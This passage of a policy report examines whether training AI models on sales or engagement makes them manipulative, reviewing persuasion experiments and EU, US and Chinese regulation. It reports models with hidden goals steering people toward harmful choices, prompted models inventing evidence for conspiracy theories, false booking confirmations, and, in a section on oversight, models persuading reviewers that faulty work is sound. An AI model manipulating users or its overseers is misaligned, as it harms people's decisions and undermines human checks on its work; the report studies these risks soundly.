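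In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Claude raised the average donation by 21 pence over the control group, and the canvassers by 7 pence.

The researchers gave the models written instructions but no training in persuasion. They used paid volunteers as participants, and they point out that experienced salespeople might do better than debaters or canvassers. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring about opinions but less so about decisions people make on the spot, because a client who signs a pension transfer the same afternoon has still signed it after her enthusiasm fades.

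General models can also influence people's choice of candidate. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American election or the 2025 Canadian or Polish election. The conversations changed preferences more than video advertisements typically do, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. According to Nature Asia, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, which may have made them more careful or more willing to go along with it. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared models directly with standard campaign advertisements and found the models to be a powerful alternative.

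The evidence on personal decisions is thinner. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu et al., 2025), 233 people made hypothetical choices about purchases or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Some talked to a neutral assistant, some to one with a hidden goal of promoting a harmful option, and others to one with the same goal and a set of psychological tactics.

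| Assistant | Financial choices that moved to a harmful option | Emotional choices that moved to a harmful option |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden goal and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The abstract gives 35.8 percent for the neutral assistant in financial choices, which would make the effect smaller but still large. The assistant's goal accounted for the whole measured effect, and adding the tactics produced no measurable increase. However, the percentages imply only about 114 financial decisions in each of the two manipulative groups, so the experiment could have missed a ten-point increase from the tactics.

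### What training, prompting and size contribute

In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues published large political experiments that show how much persuasion training adds to a model that can already persuade. They varied one thing at a time and measured the change in people's agreement on a 100-point scale.

| Change | Added persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in pretraining | 1.59 |
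| A prompt to supply facts and evidence, instead of "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 |
| A reward model choosing each reply, with open models | 2.32 |
| A reward model choosing each reply, with leading commercial models | 0.63 |
| Fine-tuning open models on about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations | 0.26, which could be chance |
| Information about the person | 0.43 |
| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o, instead of its August 2024 version | 3.50 |

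Like Chai's, the reward model selected among candidate replies, but it picked the one most likely to change the person's mind, out of at least 12. With it, a small Llama model went from moving people about 6 points to about 9, close to the gain of up to 51 percent in the paper's abstract. The leading commercial models gained less, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar. They already moved people by about 10 points, and the reward model increased that by roughly 6 percent.

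Fine-tuning on successful conversations is the method closest to the furniture retailer's training. It made no clear difference to persuasion and increased the share of accurate claims by almost 5 percentage points. These results count against the worry about the retailer's assistant, but the researchers fine-tuned their models only once, while the retailer repeats its training every week.

Most of the changes that clearly increased persuasion also reduced accuracy. The reward model lowered the open models' share of accurate claims by about 2 percentage points. Prompting GPT-4o to use facts and evidence lowered its share from 78 to 62 percent. When the researchers combined the most persuasive conditions, they estimated a shift of 15.9 points, with 30 percent of claims inaccurate. The inaccuracy doesn't seem to have caused the increase in persuasion, since telling a large Llama model to invent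 information made it less accurate but no more persuasive. A model that makes more claims probably just makes more mistakes, though these can harm a saver as much as lies can.

The difference between the two versions of GPT-4o complicates any comparison between "general" and "commercial" training. OpenAI's ordinary product updates increased the model's persuasiveness more than any method the researchers designed for that purpose, and cut the share of accurate claims by 12.5 percentage points. Nobody outside OpenAI knows why. The reward based on users' ratings can't be the cause, because OpenAI added it only in the following month's update. Still, general chatbots are commercial products too, and some of the persuasive skill they already have may come from training them to please customers.

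### The case that marketing adds little

These results support a serious objection to the worry about marketing. If they are right, a propagandist has little reason to want the furniture retailer's assistant, because anyone who wants a persuasive model can rent a leading one and write a good prompt. Further training improves the model's persuasive skill by about 6 percent at best, and that skill already exceeds that of professionals. In the wine shop trials, the model trained on successful emails only matched the staff writers, while Claude beat them with a simple prompt.

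One reply is that training matters more for small models, which people can run on their own computers, away from any supplier's safeguards. University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) quotes Hackenburg as saying that very small models can be "as persuasive as massive, proprietary AI systems". The small Llama did match the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, but the reward model that chose each of its replies was a fine-tuned GPT-4o. When the researchers fine-tuned open models without the reward model, persuasion hardly improved, so someone with only a small model couldn't reproduce the result.

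The reply is stronger when leading models refuse to help. For example, OpenAI turned down El and Zou's attempt to fine-tune a model for election speeches. A campaign refused this way might gain from a small model that a marketing company had already trained, even if it was less persuasive than the best models.

A second reply is that shops have data that laboratories lack. Javo's developers had 4.6 million conversations, about 80 times as many as Hackenburg and colleagues used to train their reward model. The people in those conversations were spending their own money and could leave at any moment. A model can learn from them when to speak, when to stop and how to keep someone from closing the window, skills that matter little with paid participants. The AI Security Institute treats such records as risky and did not publish most of the transcripts from the debater experiments, partly because,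 according to Hackenburg and colleagues, transcripts labelled with their outcomes could help someone train a persuasive model.

However, commercial records are messier than laboratory data. When a sale follows a message, a discount may have caused it, whereas the laboratory measured each person's opinion before and after the conversation. Javo's 21.6 percent advantage over a general model with the same prompt and tools is the best evidence that commercial data adds something. This is much larger than the gain of about 6 percent in politics, but it comes from sales of products Javo had learned to sell.

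The third reply is that retailers pay for persuasion training because it earns them more than it costs, and others can then use the resulting models. This is less convincing for well-funded groups. The reward model in the political experiments was trained on 56,283 conversations. At nine minutes per conversation and £12 an hour, the rate the AI Security Institute paid its later participants, the participants' time would cost about £100,000. A national campaign or a government could easily afford that without needing a retailer's model. A small group of fraudsters might not, and would benefit more from a finished model.

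The objection therefore holds up fairly well against the claim that marketing gives determined manipulators a new capability, but it doesn't address whether marketing makes models more inclined to manipulate. In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, a hidden goal was enough to change people's choices, but the researchers had to write that goal into the prompt. The pension adviser won't write such a prompt, but sales training could give a model a similar tendency without one. The model would then pressure the adviser's clients, even if it were no better at persuasion than its rivals.

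### Whether sales training teaches a model to supply facts

Sales training may not be harmless even if facts are what change people's opinions, because a sale is an action and something else may get people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) studied this with 14,779 British adults in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. A model tried to persuade each person to support a cause such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare, and they could then sign a real petition with their name and email address.

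In their second experiment, conversations with the models raised the share of people who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The researchers compared eight strategies. Prompting the model to supply facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures, raising the share by 16.2 points. Asking people to plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, building up from small commitments by 20.6, and letting the model combine all the strategies by 23.7.

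In the first experiment, the combinations of prompt and model that changed opinions more did not produce noticeably more signatures (a correlation of 0.05). But with only 15 combinations, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.5. The ranking of the strategies is better evidence, because the poor result for facts fits the other measurements. How much people felt they had learned was closely related to changes in opinion but not to signing.

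A model trained on sales would probably learn to close the deal more than to explain the product. The furniture assistant might learn to ask, "Shall I book delivery for Thursday?" as soon as a shopper seems interested. In a conversation about pensions, the same habit would lead it to press a client who is already leaning towards a transfer to sign that day. The petition results are consistent with this, since the effect on signing was greatest among people who already supported the cause. In an election, such a model might be more useful for getting supporters to vote than for winning over opponents.

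The possible gain from learning these techniques looks modest. The worst strategy had about two thirds of the effect of the best, so most of the effect came from having a persuasive conversation at all. Facts about the action itself also remain useful. In the charity experiment, Claude was told to explain what a donation would achieve.

Training on clicks can hardly teach a model to overwhelm people with information, because an email subject line or a Facebook ad has no room for 37 claims, and Meta also penalised AdLlama for length. Long sales conversations could teach a model to do this if shoppers who hear more claims buy more.

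People give up very little when they sign these petitions or make these small donations. Nobody has shown that the same techniques work when someone is deciding on medical treatment or moving their life savings.

### False claims and the effect of requiring accuracy

A model can also use its persuasive skill to make people believe false things. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model. The researchers randomly told the model to argue for or against the theory. Three of the four experiments used a version of GPT-4o.

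| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard, with permission to lie | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

OpenAI's safeguards made almost no difference, but one instruction to be accurate removed about two thirds of the harmful effect and left the beneficial effect largely unchanged. Part of the improvement came from the roughly 15 percent of conversations in which the model did not make its assigned case, many of which turned into arguments against the theory. Without those conversations, belief would have risen by about 8 points on average, so the instruction also weakened the arguments the model did make.

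Much of the remaining effect came from true statements used misleadingly, which checking each claim would not catch. The model could mention a real government secret and leave out why it had nothing to do with the theory. A sales assistant can do the same by telling a shopper that the next delivery is in five weeks without mentioning that another branch has the same sofa in stock.

The fourth experiment used newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. Belief rose by 16 to 23 points after conversations with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, but fell by 14 points with GPT-5.2, which mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions. For a pension adviser, a difference like that between suppliers probably matters more than whether a model has had some sales training.

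The adviser should instruct the model to be accurate, which takes little effort, but the instruction may work less well on a sales-trained model. Costello and colleagues note that it relies on the model's ability to identify which claims are likely to be true, and in the Old Bailey experiment, training to persuade made models worse at identifying claims they had made up. Nobody has tested the instruction on a model before and after sales training.

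### Influence outside experiments

Several writers doubt that this skill has much effect when people are free to ignore the model. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants agree to pay attention. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, takes a similar view of current models but warns that persuasion is much harder to measure than skill in mathematics or cybersecurity.

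Tadepalli's main evidence is the American midterm elections of November 2026, in which campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90 percent of the spending, then lost heavily and did worse than expected from the polls. This is weak evidence about persuasive conversation because most of the money went on advertisements rather than chatbots. Many other things also affected the result, and the Republicans might have lost by slightly more without the advertisements.

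His figures on text messages are more informative. Citing CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), Tadepalli reports that only 1.7 percent of the voters one campaign contacted replied to its chatbot. If those who replied moved by 10 points, as people do in the experiments, the average shift among everyone contacted would be 0.17 points. He also cites OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations, which found that none of the five it covered reached a sizable real audience. That report is from 2024, so it is weak evidence about current models.

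The strongest evidence for the doubters is a field experiment published in late November. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For some, the chatbot covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Others had an ordinary chatbot, then a single conversation where it openly tried to persuade them.

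Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone to have the open conversation. That seems right for most political uses. A one-point shift could still decide a close election, but only if a company used its chatbot this way on a large part of the population and the effect lasted until polling day.

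The discount should be smaller where people arrive with a decision to make, because AI persuasion does work outside experiments there, as the trials of Javo and AdLlama showed for sales and clicks. A pension adviser's clients come to talk about their pensions, and patients read a clinic's messages because they are worried about their health. Both settings are more like Kalla's single open conversation than his eight quiet weeks.

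Dalmiere and colleagues measured a small and uncertain gain from preference training, 0.03 standard deviations in the effect of a conversation. If sales training adds as much, a rough estimate from Kalla's figures is that it would change one or two yes-or-no answers in every hundred. For an adviser whose model talks to 10,000 clients, that is 100 to 200 decisions. For a campaign that texts 10,000 voters and gets replies from 1.7 percent of them, it is two or three. The campaign can text millions of people, so its total could be larger, but the training would change about 60 times as many decisions per person contacted at the adviser.

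Because attention is hard to get, marketing could also matter in a way the political experiments can't measure, since many companies train for clicks and return visits. So far the gains look too small to make much difference. If the campaign's reply rate rose by 6.7 percent, as clicks did with AdLlama, it would go from 1.7 to about 1.8 percent. The savings also look small. Simon cites an estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot, including the price of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. Making each conversation 6 percent more effective would lower the chatbot's cost to between $45 and $71.

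Companion apps are the main exception, because they already have their users' attention for hours. Chai's reward models increased the number of users still active after thirty days by up to 30 percent. Nobody has tested what happens when such an app openly recommends a candidate, a loan or a treatment to people who have talked to it every day for a year.

### Persuading the people who oversee AI

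AI oversight needs separate treatment because the people being persuaded are responsible for overseeing the model. They might be engineers who approve its code, auditors who check its behaviour, or officials who decide whether a company may release it. If a model can talk them out of their doubts, it can weaken the checks meant to catch its other faults.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that a model with aims of its own could influence an overseer's colleagues and sources of information as well as the overseer. It also questions whether the truth would win out, and whether having a second AI argue the other side would reliably help. It gives reasons to study the question but no measurements. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that a persuasive model could influence human auditors' judgment, but their participants were members of the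 public discussing policy. None of the experiments on sales training measured its effect on an overseer.

Results with the public could overstate or understate how easily a model could manipulate its overseers. Overseers have to read what the model writes, so the model already has their attention. They are also busy and may not check every claim in a long report. But when they have doubts, they can look at the records and ask a colleague, which participants in a ten-minute chat can't do. Some overseers are language models, and a tone that reassures shoppers may have no effect on them.

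Commercial training can directly reward a model for convincing the person who checks its work when that person is also the customer. A programmer who uses a coding assistant, for example, decides whether to accept its work and may also rate it. If the company trains on those ratings, training rewards the model whenever the programmer believes the work is good, whether or not it is. The false booking confirmations in the experiments by Williams and colleagues were a simple version of this. In such cases, the model doesn't need to carry a habit from one subject to another that seems very different, such as from selling sofas to persuading an auditor.

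A company could measure this by giving reviewers code with a planted fault, along with a summary written by either the original model or the commercially trained one, and comparing how often they approve the code in each case. Detecting a rise in wrong approvals from 20 to 40 percent would take about 80 reviews for each model, while detecting a rise from 20 to 25 percent would take about 1,100. Skilled reviewers are expensive, so small effects on oversight are likely to stay unmeasured for longer than small effects on sales.

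## Decide how the system should be classed under law and company rules

Small effects on a saver or a code reviewer are hard to detect, so it matters whether anyone has a duty to look for them. Under most current rules, that duty depends on what a company uses a system for and very little on how the supplier trained it. The furniture shop's assistant falls into a low risk tier, but the same model can move to a higher one if a political campaign uses it on voters. AI developers also have their own tiers, based mostly on what a model can do.

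### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, sets four levels of regulation. It bans some practices. It allows high-risk systems if companies manage the risks, document the system and arrange human oversight. Companies have transparency duties for systems that talk to people or generate content, and almost no duties for most other systems.

The duties fall mainly on the provider and the deployer. The provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and offers it under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its work. If a supplier builds the furniture assistant and the retailer puts it on its website, the supplier is the provider and the retailer is the deployer.

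Two of the bans in Article 5 of the EU AI Act concern manipulation. They have applied since February 2, 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. One covers manipulative or deceptive techniques, and the other covers exploiting someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both apply only if the system's objective or effect is to distort behaviour so much that significant harm is reasonably likely, as Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* explains. The Commission's guidelines also require a plausible causal link between the technique, the changed behaviour and the harm, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

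A furniture shop's false claim that only two sofas are left is deceptive and may well change what a shopper does. But buying an unwanted sofa is rarely a significant harm, so the EU AI Act's ban on manipulative AI probably doesn't apply. The shop is therefore unlikely to face the maximum fine of 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide turnover.

Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory text, adds that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation if they comply with the law. It therefore doesn't protect advertising that breaks consumer law, such as a false claim about stock levels, though a regulator would still have to show significant harm.

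It's less clear whether the ban applies when nobody chose the manipulative phrase. The ban covers "purposefully" manipulative techniques, and the furniture assistant's stock warnings became common only because they came before sales. But the ban also covers a technique's effect, not just its objective, and under recital 29 nobody needs to have intended the harm. The Bundesnetzagentur notes that authorities must assess each case individually and that the Commission's guidelines aren't binding, so a supplier can't be sure how a court would treat a habit that came from training.

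### High-risk uses and the changes made in 2026

The high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act include systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote. This entry leaves out tools that voters never deal with directly, such as software that plans canvassing routes. Another entry covers systems that assess whether someone is creditworthy. The list has no entry for debt advice or pension advice, although bad advice on either can lead someone to lose their home or savings.

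In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for Annex III systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It didn't change which systems Annex III lists. The duties for voter chatbots will therefore begin after France's presidential election in April 2027.

A system already on the market by the new date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A consultancy could launch a voter chatbot in November 2027 and keep offering it without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design stayed the same. The amendments don't specify whether retraining the chatbot every week on new conversations counts as a significant change.

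Since August 2, 2026, the transparency duties have required providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. Providers must also mark generated text, images and sound in a form that computers can detect, but the July amendments gave them until December 2, 2026 to do this for systems already on the market.

These duties do little about manipulation. A shopper who knows she is talking to an AI still can't check how many sofas are in the warehouse. Knowing that an AI is trying to persuade them doesn't reliably protect people either. Kalla's chatbot moved opinions far more when it argued openly than when it argued covertly.

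### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build on. The strictest rules apply to the most capable models, which the Act classes as having "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. The provider of such a model must assess and reduce the risks it could pose across society.

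The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up for the Commission in 2025, describes how a provider can do this. It lists four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour in large populations or among people who make high-stakes decisions. The second group could include officials who decide whether to release a model. The code is voluntary, and the European Parliament and Council note in their amendments that it has limited legal effect. A provider that follows it is not presumed to have complied with the law.

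Models tuned for sales will usually escape these rules. A common estimate of the calculations needed to train a language model is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of tokens, the word fragments a model reads in training. Qwen3-32B, from which Javo's developers started, has about 32.8 billion weights and read about 36 trillion tokens. That gives roughly $7 \times 10^{24}$ calculations, just under the limit.

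If each of Javo's 1.65 million sales training examples had 2,000 tokens, training on them once would add about $6.5 \times 10^{20}$ calculations to that total, or 0.01 percent. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes responsible for it as a model provider only if the modification takes more than a third as much computing as the original training. Javo's developers would have to do over 3,000 times as much training to reach that point.

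Starting from a larger model wouldn't close the gap. The model's original provider would have to assess it for harmful manipulation, but that assessment would normally cover the model as it was before the sales training. The company that then trained it to sell would not have to repeat the assessment.

### Consumer and platform law

For a shop, ordinary consumer law is much stricter than the AI Act. The EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers misleading claims, misleading omissions and aggressive selling before, during and after a sale. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal to replace the directive, describes the directive as a general safety net that applies to every trader selling to consumers in the EU.

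Under the directive, a regulator has to show only that a practice is likely to make an average consumer take a buying decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken. It doesn't have to prove significant harm. It also doesn't have to prove that the retailer intended to mislead anyone, so the retailer can't blame the model. A furniture shop that falsely claims "only two left" is therefore already breaking the law, though someone still has to discover that the claim is false. The law is less useful against a true warning written in a frightening tone.

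Platform law adds little in this case. Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act bans manipulative interfaces only on online platforms such as marketplaces and social networks, so it doesn't apply to a retailer selling its own sofas on its own website. It also excludes practices that consumer or data protection law already covers.

The proposed Digital Fairness Act, published by the Commission on November 11, 2026, would extend the ban to every trader with an online interface, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). A chat assistant would probably count as an online interface. Traders would also be subject to a list of 62 practices that are unlawful in all circumstances. Dolejš's *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* reports that ten of these are manipulative designs, including creating an impression of scarcity and presenting a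 refusal as the wrong choice. The assistant's "Don't let them down now" comes close to presenting a refusal as the wrong choice, even if its claim about stock is true.

Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal makes clear that continuing to use a service is a commercial decision. Companion apps would then have less room to argue that they aren't selling anything when a character begs someone to stay. The researchers also welcome the proposal's recognition that vulnerability can come from someone's circumstances and not just from age or disability. This might help the shopper who has just moved out on her own, but only if her circumstances are serious enough to impair her judgment.

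Protection against personal targeting is weaker. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the Commission's impact assessment favoured a ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but the proposed article on advertising covers only advertising based on profiles of children or on sensitive data, such as health or political opinions. A record of who buys after a stock warning fits neither category, so the retailer's concern would instead be the general ban on manipulation.

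A trader offering an AI agent that buys things would have to let each user choose whether to approve every contract, only some, or none. This would limit what the agent can do without permission, but it wouldn't stop an agent funded by commissions from talking its user out of comparing prices before she approves a contract.

None of this is law yet. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the text, which would apply only 12 months after entering into force. The Commission could then fine companies up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover for the infringements it handles itself. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, welcomes the new bans but argues that the proposal still leaves too much responsibility with users. In March, before the Commission had published the text, the industry groups' *Joint Statement on Digital Fairness Act* (DIGITALEUROPE, 2026)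 objected to adding regulation in areas that EU law already covers extensively.

### American and Chinese rules

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act's ban on manipulation. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, which include false claims about what is in stock, whether a person or an AI writes them. A California law in force since 2019 forbids using a bot to mislead someone about whether it is human in order to sell them something or influence their vote. The law is unusual in covering both commerce and elections. But a company can comply by disclosing the bot, and the bot may then use any pressure that other laws allow.

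California and New York have newer laws on companion chatbots that require operators to tell users they are talking to an AI and to have a plan for users who express suicidal thoughts. Both laws exempt bots that businesses use only for customer service, so neither covers the furniture assistant. An early version of California's law would have restricted rewards given at unpredictable intervals to keep people using an app, but legislators removed that part.

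China comes closer to regulating what companies optimise for. Its 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which also cover systems that generate content, forbid providers to set up algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. In December 2025 China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI that would also forbid emotional manipulation and designs meant to make users dependent. Under such rules, a company would have trouble defending its choice to reward a model for longer conversations if its own tests showed that guilt-tripping users earned the most reward. But "excessive" spending is hard to define, and a model that sells people sofas they can afford but don't need may not break the rule.

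### What AI companies track

Google DeepMind treats harmful manipulation as a capability that could become dangerous in itself. King describes an exploratory "critical capability level" for it in the company's Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches this level if people could misuse it to systematically change beliefs and behaviour through direct conversation, in ways that could lead to severe harm. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached this level, although the model changed people's beliefs and choices in some of the company's studies.

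That is a very high bar for a sales assistant. The level is also about misuse, where someone sets out to manipulate people with the model. A pension adviser isn't misusing a rented model if its sales training causes it to frighten clients.

In April 2025 OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from the categories tracked under its Preparedness Framework. The first version, from 2023, had tracked it alongside cyberattacks, weapons and autonomy. Under the revised framework, a tracked risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy, with "severe" meaning harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

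There is a reasonable case for this. Persuasion usually works gradually, and in the UK AI Security Institute's experiments most of the change in opinion had faded within months. OpenAI was also still tracking persuasion when it released the more persuasive March 2025 version of GPT-4o, so tracking didn't prevent an increase. But a framework designed for catastrophes will miss harm to one saver, which can be irreversible without being a catastrophe.

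Anthropic has also relied on rules about use. In its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, it recognised that highly persuasive models could be risky but said it didn't understand the capability well enough to make commitments about it. Its September 2025 usage policy prohibited deceptive political uses and voter targeting. The policy also required extra safeguards, including review by a qualified professional, when businesses give consumers advice in areas such as finance and health.

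Rules about use are easier to apply than a capability test, but they depend on what the customer says it is doing. A customer could avoid the refusal that El and Zou got for their election job by training a model to sell sofas and later using it to persuade voters. The supplier can monitor that later use if the model runs on its own servers, but not once the customer has downloaded the weights.

### Classifying the retailer's assistant and its later uses

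Suppose the supplier trains one set of weights on conversations from many furniture shops and rents it to the retailer, then to a debt adviser and a political campaign. The table shows how EU law treats each use.

| | Selling sofas | Advising people in debt | Persuading voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level under the AI Act | Transparency | Transparency, unless it also assesses credit | High-risk |
| Main protection against manipulation in December 2026 | Consumer law | Consumer law and the ban on exploiting vulnerability | The ban on harmful manipulation |
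| Who has to comply with it | The retailer | The adviser for consumer law; adviser and supplier for the ban | The campaign and the supplier |
| Next change | The Digital Fairness Act, if the EU adopts it | The same, plus credit duties from December 2, 2027 | High-risk duties from December 2, 2027 |
| What the AI Act makes the supplier disclose about its sales training | Nothing | Nothing | From December 2, 2027, documentation and known failures, unless it has ruled out high-risk uses |

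**In the furniture shop**, the supplier must ensure the assistant identifies itself as an AI. From the first conversation, the retailer is responsible for what the assistant tells shoppers. The bans in the AI Act bind both companies but would matter only in unusual cases, such as an assistant that targeted people with money problems and pushed them into instalment plans they couldn't afford.

**With the debt adviser**, a habit of closing sales becomes much more dangerous. Suppose a lender pays the adviser a fee for each client who takes out a loan to combine their debts. An assistant that learned to ask "Shall I book delivery for Thursday?" might ask, "Shall I send the application tonight?" The clients are in a difficult economic situation, and an unsuitable loan could do them significant harm. The ban on exploiting vulnerability forbids both the supplier and the adviser from offering or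 using a system that does this. A regulator would still have to show that the pressure led to the loan and that the loan caused the harm.

Even so, the assistant has the same risk level under the AI Act as it had in the shop. It becomes high-risk only if the adviser also uses it to assess clients' creditworthiness. If the adviser is a charity with nothing to sell, consumer law may not apply either, because the charity may not count as a trader.

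**With the campaign**, the assistant's purpose puts it in the high-risk class. Under Article 25 of the Act, a company that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over as its provider. Even if the campaign hadn't changed the model's weights, it would therefore have to manage the risks, prepare the technical documentation, arrange human oversight and assess whether the system complies from December 2, 2027.

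Consumer law mostly doesn't apply here because voters aren't buying anything. A false "last day to register" can break election law, but not the rule against false scarcity in shops. The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied since October 2025, fills part of the gap. It requires labels on political advertisements and allows online targeting with personal data only if the person supplied the data and explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. The campaign therefore can't simply upload the retailer's list of people who buy after stock warnings, but it can rent model weights that the supplier trained on the same people's conversations.

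The July 2026 amendments strengthened the supplier's duty to help a new provider. The supplier must provide enough documentation to check compliance, explain known limitations and failures, and give technical access for testing, and can now be fined for failing to do so. A campaign could use this duty to find out that the model had been trained on furniture sales and to test it against the version that came before that training.

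However, the European Parliament and Council kept an exception under which the supplier does not have to give this help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in the terms of service could therefore leave a campaign with all of a provider's duties and no right to the training history. A separate paragraph requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its parts, including models, and has no such exception. The Commission has yet to publish its guidelines on high-risk duties along the supply chain, which could explain how the two paragraphs apply together.

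The debt adviser is in a worse position than the campaign because debt advice isn't on the AI Act's high-risk list, so the supplier's duty to help doesn't apply. If the supplier refuses to say how it trained the model, the adviser can't use the Act to compel an answer.

### The case for classifying by use

The harm from a pushy assistant depends mostly on where someone uses it. A single rule for assistants that sell lamps and assistants that sell pensions would either burden lamp sellers needlessly or protect savers too little.

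Testing for transfer is also expensive. A test that compares two versions of a model in nine-minute conversations could detect a one-point gain with 9,800 people in each group. It would cost about £35,000 in participants' time. A retailer that updates its assistant every week and tests each update would spend about £1.8 million a year. Many shops would give up chat assistants, including honest ones, or buy from the few suppliers that could afford the tests.

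The evidence partly supports this approach. Nobody has shown that training on real sales makes a model better at persuading people about health or politics. Because results varied by subject area in the studies by Akbulut and colleagues, a regulator that wants to protect patients should require a test with patients. Leading general models are already more persuasive than professional canvassers, so singling out a small model because it was used to sell furniture might direct attention to the less dangerous system.

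### The case against classifying by use

These arguments are stronger for manipulative skill than for readiness to manipulate. In the Old Bailey experiment, models rewarded for persuading jurors also invented more claims when they played a nutritionist. If sales training has the same effect, that tendency will remain in the model's weights when it is used in a clinic. Testing under a rule that covers only clinical use may still detect it, but the testers won't know what to look for.

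Classifying by use also requires someone to list the dangerous uses in advance, and important ones, such as debt and pension advice, can easily be left out. A system's use can also change. A shopper might tell the furniture assistant that she can't afford the sofa and ask whether to stop paying another bill. The assistant is then giving debt advice, but the Act still classifies it by the purpose its supplier intended, which is selling furniture.

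The "significant harm" condition can also miss a large total harm made up of small losses. Take the supplier with a thousand shops from the earlier example. Its misleading messages produce about 2,500 sales a week, of which about 500 wouldn't have happened with honest messages. If the shopper loses 100 euros on each of those 500 sales, the total is 50,000 euros a week, or 2.6 million euros a year, though no single shopper has suffered much. Akbulut and colleagues measure smaller harms in their experiments because low-level harm to individuals may add up to large-scale harm to society. The ban mentions harm to groups, so a regulator might be able to count the total, but it would first have to find out that the messages had a common source.

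The compute limits make this worse because they are based on the assumption that danger grows with model size. That assumption is fair for general persuasive skill but poor for a habit of false urgency, which a small model can easily learn.

On balance, how a system is used is still the best basis for the heaviest duties. The main weakness of the rules is that a model's training history can be lost when the model changes hands. Three other triggers for duties could help with this.

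### Duties that depend on the reward

One option is to impose duties on any company that trains a model on sales, clicks or time spent. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue in *Digital Fairness Act*, a policy brief on the EU proposal, that the incentives of engagement-driven businesses predictably lead to manipulative designs. The European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* goes further and names AI companions as a candidate for a ban when they depend on advertising that rewards addiction.

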